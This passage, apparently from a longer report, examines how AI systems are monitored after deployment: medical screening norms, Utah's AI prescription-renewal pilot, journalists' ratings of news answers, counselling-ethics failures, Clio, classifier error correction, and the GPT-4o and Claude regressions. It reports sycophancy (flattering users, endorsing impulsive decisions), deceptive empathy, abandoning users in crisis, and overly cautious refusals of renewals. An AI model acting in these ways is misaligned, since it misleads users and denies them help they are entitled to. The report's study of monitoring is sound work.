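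These norms can fail to reveal problems. Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 women a year and normally finds about ten cancers, or five per 1,000. If its true detection rate fell to 3.5 per 1,000, its recorded rate would fall below the minimum of 2.5 in only about 17% of years. The detection rate also does not directly measure missed cancers, which are discovered when women fall ill between screenings. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, finished recruiting in 2022 but did not report these interval cancers until 2026. It found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

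### Discrepancy audits and X-rays that nobody reads

Radiologists also review one another's work through discrepancy audits. A second radiologist reads a scan that a colleague has reported, or compares the report with later evidence such as surgical findings. If the two differ, the reviewer grades the difference. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scheme, a score of 2 means an understandable miss and a score of 3 means that most radiologists would have got it right. A department can use these grades to count how often its reports fall short of what a competent colleague would have written.

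If a radiologist reports every scan that the software analyses, each of the software's results can be compared with the radiologist's report. That comparison is lost when software signs off normal chest X-rays by itself, which British law doesn't currently allow because a human must sign the report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample, which would restore the comparison for those scans.

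Suppose the software clears 20,000 X-rays a year as normal, and 60 of them show something serious. If radiologists read a random sample of 1,000 cleared X-rays, they can expect to find three serious cases, with a 5% chance of finding none. It would be better to mix the sample in with their ordinary work, since a radiologist who knows that software has cleared an image may look at it less carefully.

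Studies have also disagreed on what counts as a "normal" X-ray, such as whether the term covers an elderly patient with stable lung disease, whose X-ray looks different from a healthy twenty-year-old's. If the radiologists and the software differed over such cases in 3% of the sample, there would be 30 disagreements, ten times the number of serious misses. The article therefore calls for the profession or its regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals use such software. It also proposes that the software should at least meet the standards the Royal College of Radiologists sets for people who report chest X-rays.

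### Utah's prescription renewals

Prescription renewals have no numerical ranges like those set for breast screening. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles renewals of about 190 common drugs. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the pill bottle and a record of past prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

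The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

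Other accounts of these rules differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 reviews before the system could act alone. Under the signed text, 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, so physicians might never see a renewal for some drugs. Even if they found no harmful renewals among the 250, the rule of three would allow an overall rate of harmful renewals of up to 1.2%.

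The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no threshold the system must meet before moving to the next phase. State officials therefore have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of these refusals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. If those percentages apply to every case, 1,000 requests would divide like this:

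| | First physician would renew | First physician would not yet renew |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| System did not | 87 | 193 |

The physician and the system agree on 85% of these requests, with a kappa of about 0.61. The 65 cases in the top right matter most for safety, because an autonomous system would have sent those renewals to the pharmacy.

The published results also include a higher figure, the 97% of recommended renewals that at least one of the two physicians found appropriate. This is the most lenient way to combine two verdicts. If two physicians each approved 91% of requests at random, without reading them, at least one would approve about 99% of them. Neither physician accepted the remaining 3%, about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals.

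The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The reviewers could also see the system's recommendations and relied on information it had collected, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom. Doctronic's co-founder says the company can tune the system to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious refusals. That would move some of the 87 cases into the top row, but it could also raise the count of 65, and the earlier reviews would no longer describe the system in use.

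After about three months, the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic graded the disagreements between the system and the physician, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is modest evidence about how safely the system would work on its own, because a physician had authorised every renewal.

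In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late and recommended immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in.

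Critics also wanted the system to consult each patient's full medical record, which may show a failing kidney or a drug that another doctor has stopped. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office accepted that this would be better practice but argued that ordinary renewals often fall short of it. Covering doctors approve queues of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The office concluded that requiring access to medical records would hold the AI system to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

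This choice favours actual practice over ideal practice, and the office acknowledged the choice's weakness. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, whereas the AI system has only a text conversation. Past records also matter most in long-term illness. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a clinician by video, and that it record the reasons of those who decline.

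For some drugs, the office wanted a stricter norm. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before every renewal. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised the risks of these drugs. An agreement rate averaged over 190 drugs would probably not have revealed them.

About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires a review of all of them. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah was running similar pilots with other companies and two health systems had joined.

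### News answers rated by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a much larger review, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, using 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to trip the assistants up.

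The study turned journalistic norms into five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, or whether the cited source supports the claim
- separation of opinion from fact
- editorialising, which means adding words that imply a view the source did not express
- enough context for a reader who is not an expert

271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion, they chose from no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The organisers supplied examples of each grade, and project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue. That check can remove unfair criticisms, but it does little to catch faults that the first journalist missed.

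The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini raised the total considerably, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged about 34%. The total also depends on the questions. Excluding sourcing, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have given a noticeably different total, no matter how many journalists rated the answers.

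The judges had an interest in the result. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them but would not stop a journalist from judging all four harshly.

The most useful result for monitoring is a comparison over time. Among answers that the BBC rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. Easier questions may explain some of that fall. The organisers had to choose the second set further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. To follow the trend, a broadcaster needs to use the same criteria in every round and include some questions of equal difficulty.

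It also needs to repeat the exercise often. By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved to a newer model, though Gemini's had not, so the 45% figure was already partly out of date. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU concedes that its method relies too much on human reviewers to be used regularly at that scale. Automated grading, which chatbot operators already use, is the obvious alternative.

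### Chatbots measured against counselling codes

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of chatbots with counselling ethics. It lists the ways chatbots fail, whereas the EBU study gives a failure rate. The researchers worked with ten practitioners over 18 months.

Seven of the ten practitioners were peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. They wrote instructions telling language models to act as CBT counsellors, took the client's role in 110 sessions with them, and discussed the models' behaviour in 60 group meetings. The other three were licensed psychologists, who independently evaluated 27 simulated sessions. To avoid risk to real clients, the researchers created these simulations from public transcripts of sessions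 with human counsellors, having a model write the next reply at various points.

The researchers first labelled the practitioners' comments with 41 codes, then merged these into 15 violations under five themes. They linked the themes to professional standards, mostly the APA's:

| Theme | What the profession expects | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor adaptation to the client | Judgement based on professional knowledge, fitted to the person | Labelling quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking" |
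| Poor collaboration | Avoiding harm and abuse of authority | Reinforcing a client's belief that her father wished she had not been born |
| Deceptive empathy | An honest relationship of trust | Writing "I see you" to a grieving client |
| Unfair discrimination | Equal treatment | Blocking an account of abuse by a woman but not one by a man |
| Poor handling of crises | Working within one's competence and referring clients on | Turning away a lonely, depressed client without giving a crisis line |

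The study's criteria are useful, but its results are a poor baseline. They don't estimate how often each violation occurs in ordinary use, because the counsellors were exploring the models' limits and revising their instructions as they went. The client in a simulated session also never responds to the model's reply, so misunderstandings can't grow or be corrected. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, are now several generations old.

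A monitoring team could still write a yes-or-no question for each of the 15 violations and use the questions to check a random sample of current conversations. Some questions would need careful wording, because a model may exceed its competence if it keeps counselling a suicidal user but may abandon the user if it ends the conversation. The psychologists' comments suggest that, to avoid both faults, the reply should stay compassionate, explain the model's limits and tell the user where else to find help.

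### Whose norm applies, and to whom

The psychologists in this study had all practised CBT, and therapists from other schools might have judged some replies differently. All three objected when the model repeated back the client's belief about her father, because a CBT therapist would have helped her to question it. A person-centred counsellor, trained to reflect a client's feelings without judging them, might have considered the same reply good listening. Iftikhar and colleagues point out, though, that the codes of different professional bodies are largely similar and are all meant to protect people. A provider can hold its system to the duties common to all schools, such as helping someone in danger, and state in advance which school it follows on other matters.

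Another objection is that a failure rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations make errors of the kinds it looked for. For *Accuracy Matters*, Maier (2005) asked people quoted in 14 American newspapers to check the stories, and they found errors in 61% of the stories. Maier's sources counted small errors too, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 45% of an assistant's answers that had significant issues. A fair comparison would have the same raters judge answers from journalists and the assistant without knowing who wrote them.

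In counselling, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier study by some of Iftikhar's team, compared human peer counsellors with a language model. The counsellors showed more empathy but often strayed from the CBT method. The model kept to the method but was less collaborative and showed less understanding of the client's culture. Where nobody has measured how practitioners perform, a team can still check a system against what practitioners ought to do, but it can't claim that the system is better or worse than a person.

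Some norms for people do not fit a machine. Saying "I understand" is ordinary good practice for a therapist, but several practitioners in the counselling study considered it deceptive from a language model, which has no experience of its own to draw on. A reviewer who applied the human norm would reward the phrase. Others might reply that a cold response can also hurt a distressed person. A provider therefore has to choose a rule for this case instead of copying one from the profession.

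The number of people a system serves also matters. If doctors and an AI system each make one harmful prescription renewal in every 1,000, each will make 1,000 harmful renewals in a million. The doctors' mistakes would be scattered because doctors have different habits, but the system might repeat the same mistake for people who take a particular pair of drugs. If those people accounted for 2,000 of the renewals, half of their renewals could be harmful while the system's average still met the human norm.

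Supporters can answer that a single correction would fix the fault for everyone, whereas thousands of doctors cannot all be corrected at once, and that some patients have no doctor to compare the system with. The Utah office cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults lack a primary care provider. Both points are fair, but a fault can be corrected only after someone has found it. A norm for a widely used system should therefore limit the failure rate in the worst-affected group as well as the average rate.

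It may also need duties that a review of sampled outputs cannot test, such as a duty to correct mistakes. The EBU notes that news organisations have procedures for acknowledging and correcting theirs. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it. If an assistant gives thousands of people a wrong death toll, each in a private conversation, only its provider can find and tell them.

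## Chatbots in use: counting rare harms and missed failures

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude may correct code in one conversation and comfort a grieving person in the next, so no single score describes how well it works. It can also answer the same question differently each time. Its provider therefore writes questions to ask about each conversation, such as what the user wanted or whether the reply encouraged self-harm. A second AI model answers these questions for a large sample of conversations, and the provider tracks the totals. Practitioners can't rate millions of conversations a day, but the provider still needs some of their ratings to check the second model.

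### Clio: finding patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a system of this kind in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes its features, such as the language and the task the user set.
2. Software turns each task description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists, and then groups the lists that lie close together.
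3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group, but not the conversations. The model has instructions to leave out private details, Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still identifies someone. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the analysts. These steps reduce the risk but cannot guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from such summaries.

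To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Clio may be less accurate on real conversations, which change topic more than artificial ones do. It is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse. When it does, it turns off some of the privacy protections, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic banned.

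Clio can also show where other monitors go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score a random sample of conversations for how concerning each one was, then compared the average score in each group with the share that Anthropic's existing harm classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the comparison treats the model's scores as ground truth, it cannot reveal a harm that both the model and the classifiers overlook.

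Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare behaviours. Suppose an analyst samples 100,000 conversations and Clio discards groups of fewer than 50. A harm found in fewer than 0.05% of them will never appear as a group, even if all the cases are alike.

### How the companies measure usage now

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on a continuous sample of conversations, detailed enough to show changes from hour to hour. Anthropic previously studied one week of conversations at a time. A classifier labels what each conversation produced, such as an explanation, a document or code. For an earlier report in the series, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including how much freedom the user gave it and whether it succeeded.

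In the continuous sample, the mix of uses changes with the calendar. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A monitoring team could mistake the effect of such swings for a fault in Claude. If Claude gave a bad answer in 2% of personal conversations and 1% of others, its overall failure rate would rise from 1.35% on weekdays to about 1.5% at weekends without any change in Claude. The team can avoid this mistake by comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays or by measuring each kind of use separately.

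OpenAI publishes similar figures for ChatGPT. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, sorted by topic, by whether they concern work, and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing a feeling. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to the *Signals global report*, regional figures appear only where privacy thresholds allow. *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI releases the data after a delay and protects them with methods that include differential privacy, which typically adds random noise to totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. The delay makes the public figures poorly suited to detecting problems quickly, though OpenAI's own staff need not wait for them.

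Conversations alone cannot show what happened to the user afterwards. Anthropic has begun to address this by linking survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. The survey covers work, not harm, and leaves out infrequent users, but a provider could use the same design to ask whether people had acted on bad advice.

### Estimates of rare harms

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken users' grip on reality or their control over their own actions. An automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 found signs that Claude had weakened the user's grip on reality in 0.048% of them and the user's control over their actions in 0.018%. Small rates can still affect many people. The paper calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort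 reality, a broader category than conversations with signs that distortion had occurred.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.048% figure runs from 0.045% to 0.052%. That is about the width that chance variation alone would produce in a sample of this size, with no allowance for the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier had wrongly flagged one in every 5,000 harmless conversations, those errors would account for about 0.02 of the 0.048 percentage points.

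As with the weekend figures, the rate would shift if people's uses of Claude changed, because technical work such as software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk.

OpenAI published its own estimates in October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
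|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people a week. The two figures for suicide are not directly comparable, because the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

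The table measures distress among users, not harm done by ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the starting rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models handle them badly, so these figures do not show the rate in ordinary use.

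The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. If they judged half the replies undesirable, 74% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.48, well below what we would expect if there were a settled professional norm.

### When most flags are false

Even a good classifier gives misleading totals when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless conversations (its specificity). Out of a million conversations, the result would be:

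| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

The classifier flags 10,890 conversations, or 1.09%, and only 8% of those flags are correct. A provider that reported the total number of flags would overstate the number of harmful conversations elevenfold.

If the provider knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the total, using the same relation that links a bleed detector's flags to the number of patients with bleeding. Solving it for the true rate gives

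true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this case, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and applies it to language models that judge other models' outputs.

The correction can be large even when the behaviour is fairly common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to search 2,977 British police logs for signs that the people involved were vulnerable. The models found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of logs. Adjusting for errors using human reviews lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

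For rare harms, even a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly distort the corrected rate. Suppose the provider believes the specificity is 99%, but it is really 98.9%. The classifier then flags 1.19% of conversations, and the formula gives a corrected rate of about 0.2%, twice the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. If the classifier catches 80% of harms instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate is 0.09% instead of 0.1%.

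*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reaches the same conclusion algebraically and recommends spending most of the checking budget on harmless examples. To measure a false-flag rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, experts would have to confirm about 38,000 conversations as harmless. An error of a tenth of a point is still enough to double the prevalence estimate, and getting within a fiftieth of a point would take about 950,000 harmless conversations.

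Checking a sample of flags takes far less work. If experts review 1,000 randomly chosen flags and find 83 real harms, the provider can multiply 8.3% by the flagged share of 1.09% to get the rate of harms caught, 0.09%. Dividing that by the sensitivity of 90% gives an overall harm rate of 0.1%, give or take about 0.02 percentage points. This method does not require knowing the specificity.

It does need the sensitivity, and the missed cases are hard to find. In the example, only one unflagged conversation in about 9,900 is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, clinicians read a random 600 without seeing the automated verdicts. By the rule of three, finding no missed failures in a sample that size would still leave an upper limit of 0.5% on their rate, five times the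 overall rate of harm in the example. The provider can do better by sampling more heavily from conversations that a quick model scores as suspicious, then giving each one less weight in the total to correct for its higher chance of selection.

A second classifier could also check every flag. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the pair would catch 81% of the harms, and 89% of the flags they agreed on would be correct. But two language models will probably misread some of the same jokes and fictional scenes, so the gain would be smaller.

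No correction can help if the classifier cannot detect the fault. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that checked an AI agent's handling of customers' transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate.

False flags also add up when a provider counts users instead of messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000 and each person sends 100 messages a week, about 1% of unaffected users will be wrongly flagged each week. That is more than six times OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, so any provider that reports such a low rate needs a very strict classifier or a further check. OpenAI did not publish its classifier's error rates, so outsiders cannot correct its estimates. The company acknowledged that it had to accept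 some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

Trends are also hard to read. If the true rate of harm in the example doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. A new model that wrote in a slightly different style could cause the same rise by triggering more false flags. With a million conversations a day, the provider could easily tell that the rise was not due to chance, but would have to review some of the flags to learn whether harm had increased.

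### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The provider can apply such corrections only to behaviour it has decided to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

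OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and had run safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the users' reactions.

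The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A likely cause of the problem is that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the model. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, which makes its good results less surprising. A user who wants to hear that a reckless plan is brilliant may well give a thumbs-up to a model that says so, and the test would count that conversation as a success. Adding more users to the test would have made the approval figure more precise without revealing the harm.

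OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. The new tests address the fault OpenAI had missed, but giving more weight to testers' doubts is more useful against faults that nobody has yet thought to measure.

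### Two periods when Claude got worse

Claude's quality has declined noticeably at least twice because of changes to the software around the model. Anthropic explained the faults of August and September 2025 in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and those of March and April 2026 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code is the company's coding tool.

| Fault | Began | Main fix | Effect |
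|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | Worse answers |
| Faulty server settings | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | The model sometimes could not choose the likeliest next word |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Faster but less intelligent answers |
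| Software kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

In 2025, Anthropic monitored Claude with standard test sets, safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups first. Users began to complain in early August, but the company at first could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, once the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

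The routing fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of test tasks but only 60% when a request reaches the wrong server. Its overall score would fall to 79.84%, and detecting a change that small would take about 390,000 tasks. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The score in the example would then drop to 76.8%, which about 1,000 tasks would be enough to detect, but only if the tests ran on the same servers as users' requests, including the misconfigured ones.

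Some users could notice a problem that was hard to see in the average. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their later messages were likely to go there too. These users would see a run of bad answers while others saw none. Anthropic's tests also understated the problem because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls made the diagnosis harder by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations.

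Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the live systems, a check for unexpected characters, and better tools for investigating feedback. These measures did not prevent the next episode. Users again complained first, in early March 2026, and at first neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the faults. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints nine days before Anthropic published its explanation.

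Not all six faults were failures of measurement. Anthropic's tests had shown that lower reasoning effort made Claude slightly less capable but much faster. Users disagreed with the company that this was a good trade, so the dispute was over which benchmark mattered. The deleted reasoning was a failure of measurement. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

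The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests. On one test, performance was 3% lower with the instruction included. A drop on one test among many can be due to chance, but the instruction was easy to remove, so it made sense to act on weak evidence. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to release risky changes gradually and to have more staff use the same version as the public.

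In all three episodes, users' complaints helped to expose a fault that the company's tests had missed. This does not show that complaints usually work better than monitoring, because a company has little reason to publish an account of a fault that its monitors caught within an hour, and nobody can write about a fault that neither monitors nor users have noticed.

### Pooling users' reports

OpenAI and Anthropic learned of these faults partly through scattered complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such complaints systematically. People affected by a particular AI system report experiences they think may be problematic. An administrator pools the reports over time, looks for patterns, and acts when the reports meet a condition. Incident reporting laws usually require companies to report, whereas this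 scheme invites reports from users, their families or anyone else affected.

If the reports are free text, the administrator can look for patterns by using software to group similar ones, much as Clio groups conversations. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that did this with doctors' comments on an AI tool for writing medical notes, and found types of error that might endanger patients.

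If the administrator has a specific harm in mind, such as discrimination, it can use a sequential test, which limits false alarms however often someone checks the results. Suppose people over 60 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants, and a charity collects complaints about the bank's lending software. If the software treated all ages equally and everyone was equally ready to complain, about ten of the first 100 complaints would come from applicants over 60. The chance of 25 or more would be below one in 10,000.

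But people differ in how readily they complain. If older applicants were three times as likely as others to report the same experience, they would send 25% of the reports even if the software was fair. To allow for this, the method that Dai and colleagues describe assumes a limit on how much reporting rates can differ. If the charity assumes that older applicants are at most twice as likely to complain, they could send up to 18 of the 100 reports on average even if the software was fair. They would then send 25 or more by chance about one time in 18, so the charity would need to wait for more reports. The conclusion could be wrong if the assumed limit is wrong, and the charity cannot confirm the limit from the reports.

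The evidence for the approach comes mainly from other fields, since Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. Their best example is the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the extra risk was largely confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that routine analysis by age and sex could have found this sooner. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, and the customers get replies. Academics have found patterns across the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that has resulted from such patterns.

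Pooled evidence does not always lead to change either. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to record YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations had led them to a disproportionate share of those videos. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

In the GPT-4o case, users pooled some of their reports through social media. Likes and reposts showed that many people had seen the same behaviour and objected to it. This worked because sycophantic answers were widespread, easy to reproduce and often funny. Long conversations that drew vulnerable people into delusions attracted less concerted attention, though users described them on Reddit and magazines reported on them in the spring of 2025. OpenAI published its estimates for psychosis and mania that October. Reports of a fault may never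 spread if it affects only speakers of one language or looks dull in a screenshot.

A reporting scheme also depends on people recognising that something has gone wrong. A programmer whose code stops working has an obvious reason to report it. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking medication, that person may be delighted with the advice, so a relative may be more likely to report it. Other people don't know they can report a problem, or find it too much trouble. Organised groups can also flood a scheme with false reports.

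Who runs the reporting system also matters. A provider can compare reports with its record of updates and fix the fault, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. An independent body can apply public pressure, but it depends on outside funding and cannot see how many people used the system without trouble, so it cannot tell whether 500 reports reflect a common fault or a rare one.

A provider can use reports to decide what to look for and a random sample of conversations to estimate how common it is. Reports also help engineers find the cause. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy rules restricted access most tightly for conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so each complaint that included its conversation gave engineers an example they could examine.

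## What rules require and what organisations report doing

The chatbot companies mostly decided for themselves what to measure. In several other fields, official texts now require or advise organisations to monitor their AI systems. These texts name who is responsible, but the organisation usually decides how often to check and what level of performance is too low.

| Text | Who monitors | What they monitor | How often | Numerical limit |
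|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider's duty | The company that markets a high-risk system | Performance and continued compliance with the Act | Throughout the system's life, at no fixed interval | None |
| EU AI Act, deployer's duty | The organisation that uses the system | The system's operation, following the provider's instructions | No fixed interval | None |
| US banking guidance | The bank (advice only) | Whether a model performs as expected | Depends on the model | The bank's own |
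| US draft guidance on medical AI | The manufacturer (advice only) | Changes in performance after sale | Depends on the manufacturer's plan | None |
| Australian criteria | The government agency | Performance, drift, safety, cost and more | "Periodically" for testing | The agency's own |

### The EU AI Act

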